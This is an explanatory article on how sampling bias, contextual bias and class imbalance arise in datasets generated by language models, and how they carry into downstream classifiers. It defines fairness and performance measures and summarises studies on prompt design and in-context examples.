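# Bias and class imbalance in datasets generated by language models, and their effect on classifiers trained with them

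## What is a dataset generated by a language model, and what does it mean for one to be biased?

A dataset generated by a language model is a collection of examples that a model such as GPT-4 has written or labelled to train another model. The other model usually does one narrow job, such as sorting a hospital's messages or scoring loan applications. The language model is called the generator, and the model trained on its output, with or without real data, is called the downstream classifier.

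Teams use language models to generate data because real examples are scarce. Labelling costs money, privacy law restricts access to many records, and the cases that matter most are often the rarest. A clinic that wants a classifier to find emergencies in its inbox may have thousands of messages about repeat prescriptions and only a few dozen about strokes. A language model can generate another thousand stroke messages in an afternoon. But adding them may not make the classifier better at recognising strokes, or equally good for all patients, because the generated messages reflect the text the model learned from, including its stereotypes and gaps.

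### Labelling, writing and filling in tables

Early work used language models in place of human annotators. Later work used them to write whole training sets from only a description of each class, according to *Synthetic Data Characterization via Training Dynamics* (2026). *Making Large Language Models Better Data Creators* (2023) distinguishes labeling a real text from writing a text for a given label.

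*Two Directions for Clinical Data Generation with Large Language Models* (2024) tried both directions on the same task, finding nine categories of signs of Alzheimer's disease in health records. Experts had labelled 16,194 sentences from the notes of 76 patients. For the "data-to-label" direction, the language model Llama 65B labelled 16,069 real sentences from a public hospital database. For "label-to-data", GPT-4 wrote and labelled 16,047 sentences from the annotation guidelines alone. Only the first direction keeps real wording, but labels may be wrong in either, because a model can mislabel a real sentence or write one that doesn't fit its label. In *Clinical Communication Processing with Models Trained on LLM-Generated Synthetic Data*, Apartsin and Aperstein (2026) describe about 3,000 synthetic messages written as if by women recovering from a caesarean section. The prompt specified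 the writer's profile and the severity, but they warn that someone still has to check that the message matches the intended severity.

A third use is generating tabular data. The prompt contains a few real records, called in-context examples, and the model continues with new rows in the same format. *In-Context Bias Propagation in LLM-Based Tabular Data Generation* (2025) uses prompts with *k* records drawn at random from the training set. Setting *k* to zero shows what the model produces by default, and the difference between that output and the output with records measures how far the records steer the model. *EPIC* (2024), a method for tables with rare classes, draws a fresh random sample of records for each round of prompting and adds the generated rows to the original data. *Curated LLM* (2023), which targets tables with very few real rows, notes that the new rows may carry the language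 model's own biases, but that a team could also request rows for groups the table lacks.

### Augmentation, oversampling and replacement

Augmentation means adding generated examples to real training data. Oversampling means adding examples only to the classes or groups that have too few, and those examples may be copies of real ones. Replacement means training only on generated examples. A team that adds 500 generated messages of all kinds to its 1,000 real ones is augmenting. If it adds only urgent messages because it has too few of them, it is also oversampling.

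Some papers draw these distinctions differently. *Synthetic Oversampling* (2024), a theoretical paper, treats synthetic oversampling and synthetic augmentation as separate operations and derives separate results for them. Apartsin and Aperstein use "data augmentation" only for rewriting existing text, for instance by paraphrasing it or adding typing errors, and contrast it with inventing new cases.

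Apartsin and Aperstein also offer a useful shorthand for experiments, in which S is synthetic data, R is real data and an arrow points from the training data to the test data. Augmentation is R+S→R, its baseline is R→R, and replacement is S→R. Nearly all of their thirteen case studies are S→S. In one, a small language model wrote 2,799 usable patient messages, and a classifier trained on part of them judged urgency correctly in 81% of the held-out ones. This result shows how well the classifier works on generated messages, but provides very little evidence of how well it would work on real messages sent to a clinic.

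### Sampling bias, contextual bias and class imbalance

Suppose a clinic has 1,000 labelled patient messages and wants a classifier that marks each new message as urgent or not. Of the labelled messages, 100 are urgent. Patients aged 75 and over wrote 60 of the 1,000 (6%), although they send 15% of all the messages the clinic receives. These numbers are invented, but the share of urgent messages is realistic. *Students Need More Attention* (2020) describes 1,756 messages sent through a medical centre's web portal, and heart specialists marked 170 of them as urgent.

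Class imbalance is a large difference in the number of examples per label. The imbalance ratio, the size of the largest class divided by the size of the smallest, is 9 for this clinic, and "urgent" is the minority class. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues, 2026) explains that a learning algorithm that minimises its total errors can ignore such a class and still score well. It adds that overlapping classes, noisy examples and too few minority examples in absolute terms also do harm. Labelling real text does not remove the imbalance. The class counts in *Two Directions for Clinical Data Generation with Large Language Models* give a ratio of about 18 both for the sentences that experts labelled and for those that Llama labelled, although the largest class differs, compared with 2.6 for the sentences that GPT-4 wrote.

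A dataset has sampling bias when some kinds of people, places, topics or styles occur more or less often in it than in the target population, which is the set of cases the classifier will be used on. For example, the clinic's older patients wrote 6% of the training messages but will write 15% of the incoming ones. Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *AI safety evaluation in an underrepresented population*, found differences in both style and topic when they compared 2,000 real text messages from patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes, with 41 messages scripted by physicians. Colloquialisms appeared in 59.1% of the real messages and 19.5% of the scripted ones. Hazardous situations made up 8.25% of the real set and 65.9% of the scripted set.

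A dataset can have this bias only relative to some target. Basu and colleagues collected real messages from a group of patients, 3.7% of whom were recorded as Hispanic, compared with 29.2% of Medicaid members nationally. The low share is a serious defect if the classifier is meant for national use, but not if it will serve only those patients' network.

Contextual bias is an association between a label and a group, setting or wording that is stronger in the data than in the target population. If a heart clinic supplied most of the urgent examples, so that 80 of the 100 mention the chest, the classifier may rely on the word "chest" to identify urgent messages and fail to flag one about sudden weakness in one arm.

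Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, give a formal version of these distinctions. They split an input *x* into core features, which really bear on the label *y*, and attributes *a*, such as the writer's age or the clinic that the message came from. Bayes' theorem then factors the classifier's prediction:

$$P(y \mid x) = \frac{P(x_{core} \mid y)}{P(x_{core})} \cdot \frac{P(a \mid y, x_{core})}{P(a \mid x_{core})} \cdot P(y)$$

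The left-hand factor is the legitimate evidence. Class imbalance distorts the last factor, *P(y)*, and pushes predictions towards the common label. Contextual bias, which Yang and colleagues call spurious correlation, inflates the middle factor, so the attribute appears to be evidence for the label when it is not. Attribute imbalance, their term for something close to sampling bias, also acts through the middle factor and lowers the classifier's confidence on attributes it has rarely seen. Separating these shifts matters in practice because, across more than 10,000 trained models, they found that existing algorithms improved results for some of them and not for others.

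A minority class differs from an under-represented group because a label defines the class, while an attribute such as age, gender or race defines the group. For example, if the clinic asks a generator for enough urgent messages to make the two classes equal, and the generator writes all 800 in the voice of younger patients, the classes will be balanced but none of the new messages will sound like older patients.

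| | Real messages | After adding 800 generated urgent messages |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent, patient under 75 | 94 | 894 |
| Not urgent, patient under 75 | 846 | 846 |
| Urgent, patient 75 or over | 6 | 6 |
| Not urgent, patient 75 or over | 54 | 54 |
| Imbalance ratio | 9 | 1 |
| Share of messages from older patients | 6% | 3.3% |
| Urgent share, younger / older patients | 10% / 10% | 51% / 10% |

The class imbalance is gone, but the sampling bias is worse. The data also contain a contextual bias absent from the real messages, because youth is now a sign of urgency. The synthetic share of the urgent class, ρ, is 800/900, or about 0.89, so the result depends heavily on the distribution gap, which is how much the generator's urgent messages differ from real ones.

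A team can measure such changes in the data before training anything. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Evaluating Quality and Trustworthiness in LLM-Generated Data*, recommend two measures for comparing datasets. The coverage gap is half the sum of the absolute differences in group shares. The label-conditional shift is the distance between the two datasets' label proportions within each group, averaged over groups. For the clinic, the coverage gap against the incoming messages rises from 0.09 to 0.12, and the label-conditional shift against the original 1,000 messages is 0.21. Any balancing raises the label-conditional shift, since it changes the label proportions on purpose, but here all of the shift falls on one age group, which is a warning sign.

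Authors use this vocabulary loosely. *Unlocking LLMs* (Kumar, Ntoutsi and colleagues, 2024) lists sampling, contextual and class-imbalance bias together without defining contextual bias. In forensic science, "contextual bias" means that irrelevant facts about a case sway an examiner. In speech recognition, "contextual biasing" is a technique for favouring words that the situation makes likely. "In-context bias" concerns skew in the sample records of a prompt. *Synthetic Oversampling* uses "bias" to mean the systematic error of a statistical estimate, with no group or stereotype involved.

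### Measures

Accuracy is the share of test items that the classifier labels correctly. Recall for a class is the share of that class's items that the classifier finds, and precision is the share of its guesses for that class that are right. Balanced accuracy is the average of the recalls, so with two classes a coin flip scores 50%. The F1 score combines precision and recall for one class:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

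Macro F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores over the classes, whatever their size.

On a test set with 900 majority items and 100 minority items, a classifier that always answers "majority" has 90% accuracy. Its recall is 100% on the majority class and zero on the minority class, so its balanced accuracy is 50%. On the majority class, its precision is 0.9 and its F1 is about 0.95. Its F1 on the minority class is zero, by the usual convention for a class that the classifier never predicts, so its macro F1 is about 0.47. In a real mammography dataset that Intharah and colleagues discuss, always answering "majority" gives 97.68% accuracy, slightly more than the roughly 97% of a decision tree.

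Even in less extreme cases, a classifier can have high accuracy but perform poorly. In a case study by Apartsin and Aperstein on generated emergency-department complaints, a neural classifier reached 96% accuracy but only 59% recall, while a simple word-based model reached 81% accuracy and 87% recall. A hospital that fears missed emergencies might well prefer the word-based model.

Two further measures compare groups. In the notation of Zhang and colleagues, where Ŷ = 1 is the favourable decision and *A* is the attribute that separates groups *a* and *b*, the statistical parity difference is

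$$\left| P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=a) - P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=b) \right|$$

The equal opportunity gap makes the same comparison only among people who truly belong to the positive class, so it is the difference between the groups' true positive rates. For the clinic, the favourable decision is an "urgent" flag, which brings a quick call back. If the classifier flags 12% of younger patients' messages and 7% of older patients', the statistical parity difference is 5 percentage points. If it flags 80% of younger patients' real emergencies and 50% of older patients', the equal opportunity gap is 30 points. If older patients have more emergencies, a classifier that flags both groups at the same rate can look fair by statistical parity and still miss more of the older patients' emergencies.

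### Mitigate, propagate and amplify

Generated data mitigates a bias if the downstream classifier trained with it shows less of that bias than a classifier trained on the real data alone. It propagates the bias if both classifiers show it to about the same degree, and amplifies it if the downstream classifier shows more. If the real-data classifier has an equal opportunity gap of 20 points, a downstream gap of 10 points is mitigation and one of 30 is amplification. A bias that is absent from the real data but introduced by the generator also counts as amplification.

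The comparison is valid only if both classifiers have the same design and the same real test set, and if the difference in their results is larger than a change of random seed would produce. The result also applies only to the measure used. For example, the clinic's 800 messages might raise a classifier's recall on urgent cases but also widen its gap between age groups.

Researchers often use another baseline, the bias of the language model that generated the data. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Bias Inheritance in LLM-based Data Augmentation on Downstream Tasks*, write that models trained on synthetic data may "propagate and amplify" the generator's biases. A classifier could inherit some of those biases and still be less biased than one trained on a badly skewed real dataset.

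### Cheap remedies

Mitigation alone does not show that anyone needed a language model. For that, the generated data has to beat methods that cost almost nothing.

Random oversampling copies randomly chosen examples from the minority class until the classes are as close in size as the team wants. It adds no information, and a flexible model may memorise the copies.

Reweighting keeps the data unchanged but makes each minority example count for more in the training loss, the quantity that training is meant to minimise. In the clinic's case, a weight of 9 on each urgent message gives the two classes equal influence, and the total loss is the same as if every urgent message appeared nine times. A related method leaves training unchanged and lowers the score at which the finished classifier labels a message urgent.

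SMOTE, which Chawla, Bowyer and colleagues introduced in 2002 in *SMOTE*, makes new minority points out of old ones. It takes a minority example, finds its nearest neighbours within the same class (five by default), picks one at random and places a new point somewhere on the line between the two:

$$x_{new} = x_i + \lambda (x_j - x_i), \qquad \lambda \sim U(0,1)$$

With a λ of 0.3, SMOTE combines a patient aged 60 with a temperature of 38.0 °C and one aged 70 with 39.0 °C into a new patient aged 63 with 38.3 °C. In the original experiments on mammography data, decision trees trained with heavy copying grew much larger than those trained with SMOTE and recognised the minority class less well. SMOTE needs numbers, so for text it must use numerical representations of sentences, and it produces no readable message. Yousefimehr, Ghatee and colleagues (2026) note in their review, *Data Balancing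 Strategies*, that it can also create misleading points near the border between classes. They find that no balancing method is best on all data.

SMOTE is a weak baseline, or at least an easy one to beat in published papers. In the papers that Intharah and colleagues audited, new variants beat SMOTE in 79% of the comparisons that their inventors ran and that had a winner, but independent studies found that the gains shrank with strong learners and tuned thresholds. Intharah and colleagues want any new generator of tabular data tested against class weights and a tuned threshold.

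## How do sampling bias and contextual bias get into generated data?

A team that asks a generator for 800 urgent patient messages fixes the label and the number. Everything that the request leaves open, such as the patient's age or the complaint, depends on the generator's probabilities. For any such attribute *a*, the share in the finished dataset is

$$p_G(a) = \sum_y p_G(a \mid y)\, p_G(y)$$

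Here *p_G(y)* is the mix of labels, which the team chooses, and *p_G(a | y)* is the mix of attributes within each label, which comes from the generator. Sampling bias is an error in *p_G(a)*, and contextual bias is an error in how *p_G(a | y)* changes from one label to another. *p_G(a | y)* depends on the generator's training, the rule for choosing words, the wording of the prompt and any examples in it.

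### The generator's prior

A generator's prior is the distribution of people, places and topics that it produces when the prompt gives no guidance. A language model learns by predicting text, so its output favors whatever writers mention often, and a group they seldom mention will be rare in it even if that group is large in the population. Suppose most accounts of heart attacks in the training text describe middle-aged men with chest pain. When asked for urgent patient messages, the generator will then write mostly about such men. The dataset loses the patients who are rarer in the training text, and the label "urgent" becomes associated with being male and having chest pain.

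Preference training, a later stage, narrows the prior further. Annotators compare pairs of answers, and the developer adjusts the model towards the ones they prefer. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) describes evidence that these annotators tend to favour answers that the untuned model already gave a higher probability, even when both answers are equally correct. A model that learned their preferences perfectly would therefore still lean towards conventional text, and collecting more comparisons doesn't remove the effect.

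Character names are an easy place to see this, because anyone can count them. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, used 20 models to generate 44,782 stories in four languages. If name *i* occurs *c_i* times among *N* characters, the probability that two characters drawn at random share a name is

$$SR = \frac{\sum_i c_i(c_i - 1)}{N(N-1)}$$

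With an ordinary prompt, this averaged 7.3%, about what 14 equally common names would give. The paper also cites work that traced a recurring story pattern, a lighthouse combined with the name Elias, to 3,053 stories in the post-training data of an open model.

The prior affects groups of people in the same way. *The Personality Trap* (2026) gave five language models sets of answers to personality questionnaires and asked them to generate a person to match each set. All five showed sampling bias by producing too many young, educated, white, heterosexual and Western people. When the study raised the scores for psychoticism, a trait in one of the questionnaires, to the maximum, several models showed contextual bias by producing too many non-binary and LGBTQ+ people.

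Generated data can be too varied as well as too narrow. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* also found combinations of model and dataset where the output was more varied than the real data. Its results suggest that fine-tuning on the target data can correct either problem, but a team has to measure how varied its generated data is to know which one it has.

### Decoding

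A language model gives a probability to every possible next token, meaning a word or part of a word. A decoding rule then picks one, and the most common adjustment to that rule is the temperature, *T*, which changes each probability *p_i* to

$$q_i = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

A temperature of 1 leaves the token probabilities unchanged, and a lower temperature makes likely tokens more likely and the rest less likely. If a single token decided whether the patient writing a message was 75 or over, and the model gave this a probability of 15%, only 3% of messages would come from these patients at a temperature of 0.5.

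Another common setting, top-p, keeps the smallest set of the most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least *p* and discards the rest. If the older patient had a probability of 6%, a top-p of 0.9 would remove older patients from the dataset, because the alternative alone covers 94%. In real text, no single token determines a person's age, but small preferences for the more likely word add up over the length of a message.

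*Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026), a paper about generating conversations with experts, points out that sampling by likelihood least often produces the conversations for which synthetic data is most useful. These are the rare, difficult and safety-relevant ones, such as those in which someone's disclosures escalate or a confusion goes unresolved.

Changing the decoding rule can't restore outputs the model has stopped producing, though. Mozo Quesada and colleagues cite an analysis by Liu of models answering a set of factual questions. After preference training, between 40% and 79% of the questions got answers that all meant the same thing. Liu attributed this to the learned distribution, with decoding playing little part. A higher temperature makes all unlikely tokens more common, including wrong ones.

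### Prompts that name only the label

*Large Language Model as Attributed Training Data Generator* (Yu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2023) examines the effect of prompts that name the label and little else. The researchers used GPT-3.5 to generate training sets for four tasks: sorting New York Times articles into 26 topics, Amazon reviews into 23 product categories, Reddit posts into 45 community topics and Stack Exchange questions into 50 topics. For the news task, the simple prompt told the model to act as a news writer and write an article on a given topic for the New York Times.

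To measure regional bias, Yu and colleagues labelled by hand the location of 100 articles from each version of the news dataset. They then trained a classifier on generated articles whose prompts had specified a continent, and used it to estimate the location of all the other articles. It placed 68.01% of the articles from the simple prompt in North America and 0.69% in Africa. These figures are rough, because its predictions matched the hand labels on 96% of the real articles but only 82% of those from the simple prompt, many of which had no clear location. The hand labels show the same strong lean towards North America.

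The real New York Times articles have the same overall geographic skew, so it is hardly a sampling bias by that standard, although it would be a serious one in a classifier meant for African news. The differences within topics are harder to justify. Real tennis articles were set in North America far more often than in Oceania, but the articles generated with the simple prompt reversed this pattern. A classifier trained on them could learn to treat Australian place names as a sign of tennis.

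Yu and colleagues addressed this by specifying more in the prompt. They asked GPT-3.5 which attributes matter for a news article and what values each could take, then picked the best suggestions by hand. This gave 10 subtopics for each topic, six continents, five writing styles and two lengths, or 600 combinations per topic. Each new prompt used a random combination. In the hand-checked sample, 96% of the generated articles matched the requested continent. The mix of locations was roughly balanced.

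They then trained a classifier (BERT, a small language model) on each dataset and tested it on real text:

| Accuracy on real test data (%) | Simple prompts only | Attributed prompts only | Real data only | Real + simple | Real + attributed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | 75.5 | 81.3 | 83.8 | 85.6 | 87.5 |
| Amazon reviews | 57.3 | 66.1 | 82.2 | 81.9 | 84.0 |
| Reddit | 53.5 | 63.3 | 84.2 | 85.1 | 86.1 |
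| Stack Exchange | 42.9 | 49.0 | 67.6 | 74.5 | 76.9 |

Attributed prompts beat simple prompts on all four tasks and matched them with only 5% of the budget. Classifiers trained only on data from attributed prompts came close to those trained on real data for news, but fell far short on the other three tasks. Adding the generated data to real data improved results on all four tasks, while adding data from simple prompts slightly lowered accuracy on Amazon reviews. Part of the gain may not come from the attributes, because the combined training sets were about twice as large and the generated half had equal numbers of examples per class.

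The attributed prompts varied subtopic, style and length as well as location, so the table doesn't show whether removing regional bias by itself improves a classifier. Yu and colleagues also did not report accuracy separately for articles from different continents. They did show that variety matters. Accuracy usually fell when they held one attribute at a single value and let the others vary, and combining the best single value of every attribute did worse than choosing values at random.

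Their results also rule out sharpened decoding as the source of the skew, since they ran GPT-3.5 at a temperature of 1 with no top-p cutoff. Raising the temperature to 2 improved the accuracy of the simple-prompt news classifier only from 76.0% to 76.6%.

Attributed prompts control only the attributes they list. If the patient's age isn't listed, it still follows the generator's prior. On Reddit, the average similarity between two posts of the same class, on a scale where identical texts score 1, was 0.82 with simple prompts, 0.47 with attributed prompts and 0.26 in the real data. In the news articles, the vocabulary grew only from 20,600 different words with simple prompts to 21,400 with attributed prompts, compared with 70,800 in the real articles.

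The more recent *Privasis* (2026) uses the same method to generate a very large set of artificial records that contain private-looking details. Its prompts specify the type and format of each record. Without those variables, the records' diversity dropped sharply, even though the pipeline had a separate component for preserving it.

Telling a generator what to avoid works much less well. When Mozo Quesada and colleagues banned the most overused names, other names became overused instead. The ban also more than halved the share of names that appear in civil registries. The rate of shared names fell by 89% when the model instead wrote each story with placeholders and then proposed several sets of names with a probability for each. Adding a running count of names already used in the dataset raised the reduction to 95%. A single prompt doesn't include such a count, so it cannot correct a skew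 that only shows up across thousands of examples.

### Newer generators

GPT-3.5 is several generations old, but the skew has not gone away in its successors. Cao, Thomas and Acuna Agost (2026), in *When LLMs Imagine People*, repeatedly asked each of 12 models for 20 "diverse" user profiles, until they had 10,000 different ones per model. Each profile gave a name, gender, ethnicity, sexual orientation, social class, education, occupation and main interest. For 16 pairs of attributes, such as ethnicity and occupation, they then computed Cramér's V, a standard measure of association:

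$$V = \sqrt{\frac{\chi^2}{n \cdot \min(k-1,\, r-1)}}$$

In this formula, χ² measures how far the observed counts depart from independence, *n* is the number of profiles, and *k* and *r* are the numbers of categories in the two attributes. Cao and colleagues rescaled the result so that values above 1 exceed the usual threshold for a large effect. The average over the 16 pairs fell from 0.803 for GPT-3.5 to 0.678 for GPT-4o, then rose to 0.838 for GPT-4.1 and 0.950 for GPT-5, though the small GPT-5 nano averaged only 0.707. The association between ethnicity and occupation rose from 0.796 in GPT-4o to 1.368 in GPT-5, but the association between gender and social class fell from 0.542 to 0.398.

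These scores measure associations within the generated data, without comparing them to those in real populations. Ethnicity and occupation are related in real populations too, so a high score reflects contextual bias only to the extent that it exceeds the real association. The audit does show that later releases do not always have weaker associations. *Measuring Stereotype and Deviation Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) compares the shares of demographic groups in text from four widely used models with US population statistics and reports large discrepancies.

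Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, tested a larger and more recent set of models against real individuals. They gave 37 models the profiles of Lithuanian employees and had them answer the same 68-question survey as those employees. The standard deviation of a real person's answers was 1.19 points, compared with 0.79 for a synthetic respondent's. Neither an instruction to avoid bias nor real people's answers in the prompt closed the gap. A regression model trained on the synthetic answers did worse on real people than predicting the average (an R² of −0.14, compared with 0.28 for one trained on human answers).

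The synthetic answers reproduced group differences better. Changing only the job level in a profile shifted the answers by 0.49 standard deviations, close to the 0.46 gap between managers and other staff in the real survey. Changing the gender shifted them by only 0.06. When the prompt describes the person in detail, as here, the generator may get the differences between groups about right but lose the variety within them.

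The newest OpenAI model in Cao and colleagues' audit was GPT-5, which OpenAI has since replaced, so their exact scores may not apply to current models. But these measurements show no sign that the problem is fading on its own.

### Words that give the label away

Contextual bias can also involve ordinary words. Proebsting and Poliak (2025), in *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, studied this using natural language inference. Each item in this task has two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and is labeled by whether the hypothesis follows from the premise, contradicts it or does neither. The label should not be predictable from the hypothesis alone. They gave three models from 2023 (GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B) the instructions that human workers had followed to create a well-known dataset, and collected about 134,000 training pairs from each model.

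They then trained classifiers that saw only the hypothesis. Guessing among the three labels would be right about a third of the time. The classifiers reached 72% accuracy on the human-written dataset, which was already known to contain such clues, and between 86% and 96% on the generated ones. Ten words were enough to pass 60% accuracy on generated data.

These biases arise because language models favour likely text. For example, a writer could contradict a premise about two women hiking with any of thousands of activities that rule out hiking. But GPT-4 wrote "swimming in a pool" more than 10,000 times across the training pairs it generated, and 92% of the appearances of "swimming" were in pairs labelled "contradiction". A classifier trained on these pairs can do well by associating the word "swimming" with that label, without comparing the two sentences.

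The bias comes from how often the same correct answer recurs, not from label errors. In a sample of 300 items, Proebsting and Poliak agreed with 94.3% of the labels on GPT-4's pairs and 92.7% of those on the human-written pairs. A team that checked only whether each example fits its label would therefore have accepted the GPT-4 dataset.

Some of the give-away words came from the prompt. The instructions included a sample hypothesis for each label, and the neutral one contained the words "Someone" and "catch". In Llama's output, "Someone" occurred 4,092 times, almost always with the neutral label, so one example was enough to create an association between word and label that has nothing to do with inference.

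### Skewed in-context examples

In-context examples are supposed to pull the output away from the generator's prior and towards the real data, but they also add skew, some of it by chance. Older patients wrote 6% of the clinic's 1,000 labelled messages, so about 29% of random samples of 20 messages contain none from older patients, and about 89% contain no urgent messages from them. These chance differences roughly cancel out if the team draws a new sample for each request, although older patients' 6% share remains too low. If the team reuses one sample for thousands of requests, that sample's chance skew affects the whole dataset.

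Recasens, Gutierrez and colleagues measured how far skew of this kind travels in *In-Context Bias Propagation in LLM-Based Tabular Data Generation*, which first appeared in 2025 and which they later revised. They tested four open models with between 7 and 70 billion parameters: Mistral-7B, Granite-8B, Mixtral-8x7B and Qwen-70B. The prompts held 20 to 100 records, and each setting produced 5,000 rows. Their working model treats the output as a mixture:

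$$D_G \approx (1 - \alpha_k)\,\tilde{D}_0 + \alpha_k\,\Phi_M(D_P)$$

*D_G* is the distribution of the generated rows, and *D_P* is the distribution of the records in the prompt. *D̃₀* is the prior, the distribution of the output when the prompt contains no records. *Φ_M* represents any changes model *M* makes to *D_P* when imitating it. The weight *α_k*, between 0 and 1, is the influence of the prompt when it contains *k* records. The idea comes from a theory that in-context learning approximates Bayesian updating, where the prior comes from training and the evidence comes from the examples.

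Suppose, using invented figures for the clinic, that the generator by default writes 2% of its messages as an older patient, that older patients account for 6% of the records in the prompt, that *α_k* is 0.8 and that the model imitates group shares exactly. Their share of the output will be 0.2 × 2% + 0.8 × 6% = 5.2%. Adding records improves this share by moving it closer to 6%, but it will never reach the 15% in the incoming messages. If the default had been 12%, adding records would have made the result worse. Whether more examples help therefore depends on whether the records or the generator's default is closer to the target population.

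The experiments fit the model well for simple group shares. Using census records, Recasens and colleagues varied the proportion of Black people among the examples in the prompt and drew the other attributes from the language model's own output. In all four language models, the proportion in the generated rows rose roughly linearly with the proportion in the prompt, and the same happened with women. They also fitted a slope, *β_k*, relating the drift of the output to the drift of the prompt, and in every model it rose with each increase in prompt length from 20 to 80 records. Longer prompts are a common way to make generated tables more realistic, but they make the output follow the examples more closely, including any skew in them.

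A model can copy an association between group and label from its prompt even when it is asked for groups of equal size. In the next experiment, each request asked for the same number of women and men. Half of the men in the examples had high incomes, and the researchers varied the rate among the women. As the women's rate rose in the prompt, it also rose in the generated data, while the men's rate stayed near one half in Mixtral-8x7B's output. The increase was steeper with 80 records than with 20. The more capable models copied the skew more precisely. Qwen-70B had the steepest increase of the four models, and Mixtral-8x7B had a steeper one than the smaller Mistral-7B, where the men's rate also changed somewhat.

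Patterns that involve two attributes at once also transfer, and they are much harder to notice. For example, 80% of the Black women and white men in a set of examples might have high incomes, but only 20% of the white women and Black men. If the four groups are the same size, the rate is 50% for women, men, Black people and white people, so checking one attribute at a time finds nothing. Recasens and colleagues put a pattern like this into their prompts, also with equal group sizes. Granite-8B reproduced it, and the gap between the groups widened as the number of examples grew.

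The bias still transferred when the standard prompt's instruction to mirror the relationships in the examples was removed, so that instruction doesn't fully explain the transfer.

### From generated rows to predictions

To test whether the skew reaches a downstream classifier, Recasens and colleagues generated tables from prompts of 80 records. In each prompt, 0%, 30% or 60% of the records carried an artificial link between a group and a label, and the rest were real. They trained a random forest classifier on the generated rows alone and tested it on real people's records. The table shows the results for Compas, a set of US criminal records used to predict whether a defendant will reoffend within two years. The gap is the absolute statistical parity difference between African-American defendants and everyone else. Each cell gives the values for 0%, 30% and 60% skewed records.

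| Generator | Gap in generated rows | Gap in predictions on real people | Macro F1 on real people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite-8B | 0.13 / 0.25 / 0.33 | 0.12 / 0.32 / 0.29 | 0.59 / 0.56 / 0.57 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.19 / 0.38 / 0.43 | 0.05 / 0.27 / 0.35 | 0.52 / 0.49 / 0.55 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 0.14 / 0.25 / 0.41 | 0.23 / 0.27 / 0.43 | 0.54 / 0.53 / 0.53 |
| Qwen-70B | 0.51 / 0.72 / 0.85 | 0.34 / 0.43 / 0.57 | 0.56 / 0.56 / 0.56 |

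Each time the share of skewed records in the prompt rose by 10 percentage points, the gap in the generated rows grew by about 3 points for Granite-8B and nearly 6 for Qwen-70B. Most of this gap carried over to the classifier's predictions. Macro F1 hardly changed, so a team checking only overall performance would have missed the change. Because the generated rows are this sensitive to the prompt, someone who supplies some of its records could bias a classifier on purpose.

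Checking the generated table as a whole would not have helped much either. In Qwen-70B's census rows, a measure of departure from the real associations rose from 0.081 to 0.233 for the protected attribute and income, but only from 0.108 to 0.116 among the other columns.

The language model's prior can add bias even when the records in the prompt are not skewed. A random forest trained on real Compas data has a gap of 0.13. When the prompt contained no skewed records, classifiers trained on rows from Qwen-70B and Mixtral-8x7B had gaps of 0.34 and 0.23. The classifier trained on Mistral-7B's rows had a gap of 0.05, but its macro F1 was 0.52, compared with 0.62 for the classifier trained on real data.

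A smaller gap between groups does not always mean less bias. In a dataset for predicting diabetes, the skewed records associated the disease with people in their twenties, contrary to the real pattern. The gap between age groups in the classifiers' predictions shrank for all four generators, from 0.37 to 0.19 for Qwen-70B. A classifier trained on real data has a gap of 0.29, because age is related to diabetes. The skewed prompts therefore made the classifiers fairer by statistical parity, even though the classifiers had learned a false association.

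Removing race from the classifier's inputs reduced the Compas gap, but it still rose gradually with the skew, probably because other columns carry some of the same information. The effect also depended on the type of classifier. In a separate comparison on Granite-8B's rows, the gap widened for three classifiers and narrowed for the random forest. That comparison gives the random forest a gap of 0.52 with no skewed records, while the main results give 0.12 for what appears to be the same setting. Because the baselines are this unstable, small differences between individual cells deserve little weight, but the steady rise across models is more convincing. All these classifiers were trained only on generated rows, and mixing in real data might well weaken the effect.

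### Corrections to the prompt

Recasens and colleagues tried five corrections with 30% skewed records in the prompt. Three of them select records: a random subset, a subset with equal group counts, and a subset with nearly equal label rates across groups. To build the last one, they removed records one at a time, always choosing the record whose removal left the smallest statistical parity difference, until the difference was no more than 0.02. The fourth correction drops the records most strongly correlated with the protected attribute. The fifth leaves the records alone and adds an instruction to balance the labels across groups. These are the resulting gaps in the predictions for Compas:

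| Correction | Granite-8B | Mixtral-8x7B | Qwen-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.43 |
| Random subset | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.39 |
| Equal group counts | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.41 |
| Equal label rates | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.36 |
| Dropping correlated records | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.42 |
| Instruction to balance | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.05 |

Equalising the label rates was the most dependable method. It lowered the gap for all three generators here and also on the census data. But some of the apparent success of the selection methods may be noise. A random subset should contain the same share of skewed records as the full prompt, and Granite-8B's generated rows were no less skewed with a random subset (0.26, compared with 0.25), yet the gap in the predictions halved.

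The instruction produced the most dramatic result in the table, a gap of 0.05 for Qwen-70B, but macro F1 fell from about 0.56 to 0.39, so the classifier was fairer mainly because it performed worse overall. On the census data, the same instruction widened the gap slightly for both Qwen-70B and Mixtral-8x7B.

None of the methods that select records helped much for Qwen-70B on Compas. The mixture model suggests this is because selection changes only *D_P*, and Qwen-70B's rows were already heavily skewed when every record in the prompt was real. Even with equal label rates for each race, the data can also contain patterns that combine race with age or criminal history, and the classifier can learn them.

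A correction that improves one fairness measure can worsen another. On the census data, equalising the label rates cut the statistical parity difference of Qwen-70B's classifier from 0.12 to 0.01, but its equal opportunity gap rose from 0.09 to 0.36.

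## How does class imbalance arise in generated data, and why do equal counts not remove it?

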